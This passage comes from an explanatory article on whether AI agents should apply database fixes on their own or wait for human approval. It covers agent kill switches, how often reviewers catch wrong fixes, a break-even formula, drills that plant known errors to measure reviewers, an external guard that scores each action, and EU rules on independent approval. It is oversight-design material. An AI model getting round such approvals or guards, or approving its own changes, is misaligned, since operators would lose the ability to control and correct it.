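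Earlier trials no longer establish an agent's error rate after a change to its model, prompt or tools, which can change how it behaves, or to the database's schema or version, which changes what it needs to know. Google tests its agents every night on recent incidents. In November 2026, AWS documented a way to replay past investigations, which should make comparisons easier. Google Cloud warns that repeated investigations can give slightly different results, so the team should run each incident several times. The extra runs measure consistency and don't count as independent trials.

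The team also needs a way to stop the agent and work without it. Google's engineers can pause all agents' actions at once, block new ones or withdraw permission for automatic changes. Malesevic and Heiser, in a shorter article also titled *AI in SRE*, add that every agent needs an automatic or manual backup, and that plans for major disruptions must account for failures of the AI itself.

### Do human reviewers catch the errors?

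Mehta's main argument for autonomy is that a person who has to approve every meaningful action is "still operating the system one click at a time". The wait for approval matters most at night. In an example from Microsoft's documentation, a memory alert fires at 3:47 a.m. The agent finds memory use at 94%, notes that a restart fixed a similar problem before, and waits for someone to press a button.

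But much of the time saved comes from faster investigation. In controlled comparisons at Google, showing engineers a likely cause cut the average time to mitigate an incident by 10%, with people still making the changes. Google also reports a reduction of about 44% from dashboards that gather evidence automatically. DBAgent's 87% also came from a system that advised engineers. Letting an agent apply its own fixes saves only the additional time between its recommendation and the engineer's decision.

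An agent's advice doesn't always save time. D'Antonio and Xie (2025), in *Human-in-the-Loop Runbook Improvement with Agentic Support Automation*, followed an advisory agent at AWS through 232 incidents over 17 weeks. Resolution times fell during the first phase, but the paper's weekly figures imply that the average for automatic alarms rose from 4.2 days in that phase to 4.7 days in the second. The study had no control group, and a few long cases could have raised the second average.

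Approval helps only if the reviewer notices mistakes. Suppose that approval takes B minutes and the reviewer catches a share c of the wrong fixes. Automatic action then beats approval if:

p < B / (c × (B + H))

With a 20-minute delay and a 600-minute restore, the limit is 3.2%, as before, if the reviewer catches every error. It rises to 6.5% if the reviewer catches half the errors, and to 32% if the reviewer catches only a tenth.

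A careless approval adds more delay than protection, but that doesn't make it safe to automate an agent that is wrong 30% of the time. With or without the approval, the operator would face frequent restores, so an engineer should investigate independently instead.

No study of database incidents covered here measures c, and the nearest evidence is mixed. Engineers who used ARGUS were sceptical of its proposed fixes, which suggests they didn't approve everything. In Pinto's incidents, however, people repeatedly let plausible but wrong fixes into production. Those fixes fit the available evidence, so reviewers who relied on it had little reason to object.

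Reviewers may also become less careful as they receive more proposals. Papapanagiotou and colleagues warn of fatigue and "rubber-stamping" when AI multiplies the amount of code people must review. They give no measurements and discuss code rather than incidents, but an engineer who has just woken up could plausibly rubber-stamp a fix too.

Time pressure can affect the decision even when the agent presents the risks. In a Microsoft demonstration, an application had lost access to its database. The quick option was to open the database server to public network access, which was intended for systems outside production. The other repairs were slower and more secure. The presenter approved the quick option, which was reasonable for a demonstration, but an engineer would also be tempted to choose the fastest option during a real outage.

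Operators can measure c, the share of errors a team catches, by planting known errors in practice incidents. Some of these should be fixes based on old tickets, because they look convincing. If a team catches eight of ten planted errors, the 95% interval for its true rate is about 44% to 97%, so a reliable estimate needs many drills. The approval request should show which checks failed or never ran, as well as the evidence in favour of the fix.

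Mehta proposes a middle course in which a guard outside the agent scores each action by its operation, target and evidence. Low-risk actions with current evidence would proceed, and the rest would go to a person. This fits the break-even formula better than a single rule for all changes. Microsoft is still building the guard, and before relying on it, an operator would need to know how often it passes a bad fix.

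### Official rules

EU law already affects financial firms' decisions about applying an agent's fixes. Since January 2025, the Digital Operational Resilience Act has required banks, insurers and other financial firms to record, test, assess, approve, implement and verify changes to their computer systems in a controlled way. It sets no acceptable error rate for an agent.

The detailed rules under the act also require the people who approve a change to be independent of those who request it or carry it out. An agent that proposed, approved and applied its own fix would be hard to reconcile with this requirement. A design like Google's comes closer because a separate program with fixed rules can block the agent, but a bank would need to ask its supervisor whether this counts as independent approval. The rules allow for emergency changes, which the firm must document and reassess afterwards.

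An ordinary database assistant probably falls outside the high-risk category of the EU's AI Act, which includes AI that serves as a safety component in critical digital infrastructure. For systems inside the category, the act requires human oversight and mentions the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. An approval button alone would be weak evidence of such oversight if the operator had never tested whether reviewers catch mistakes.
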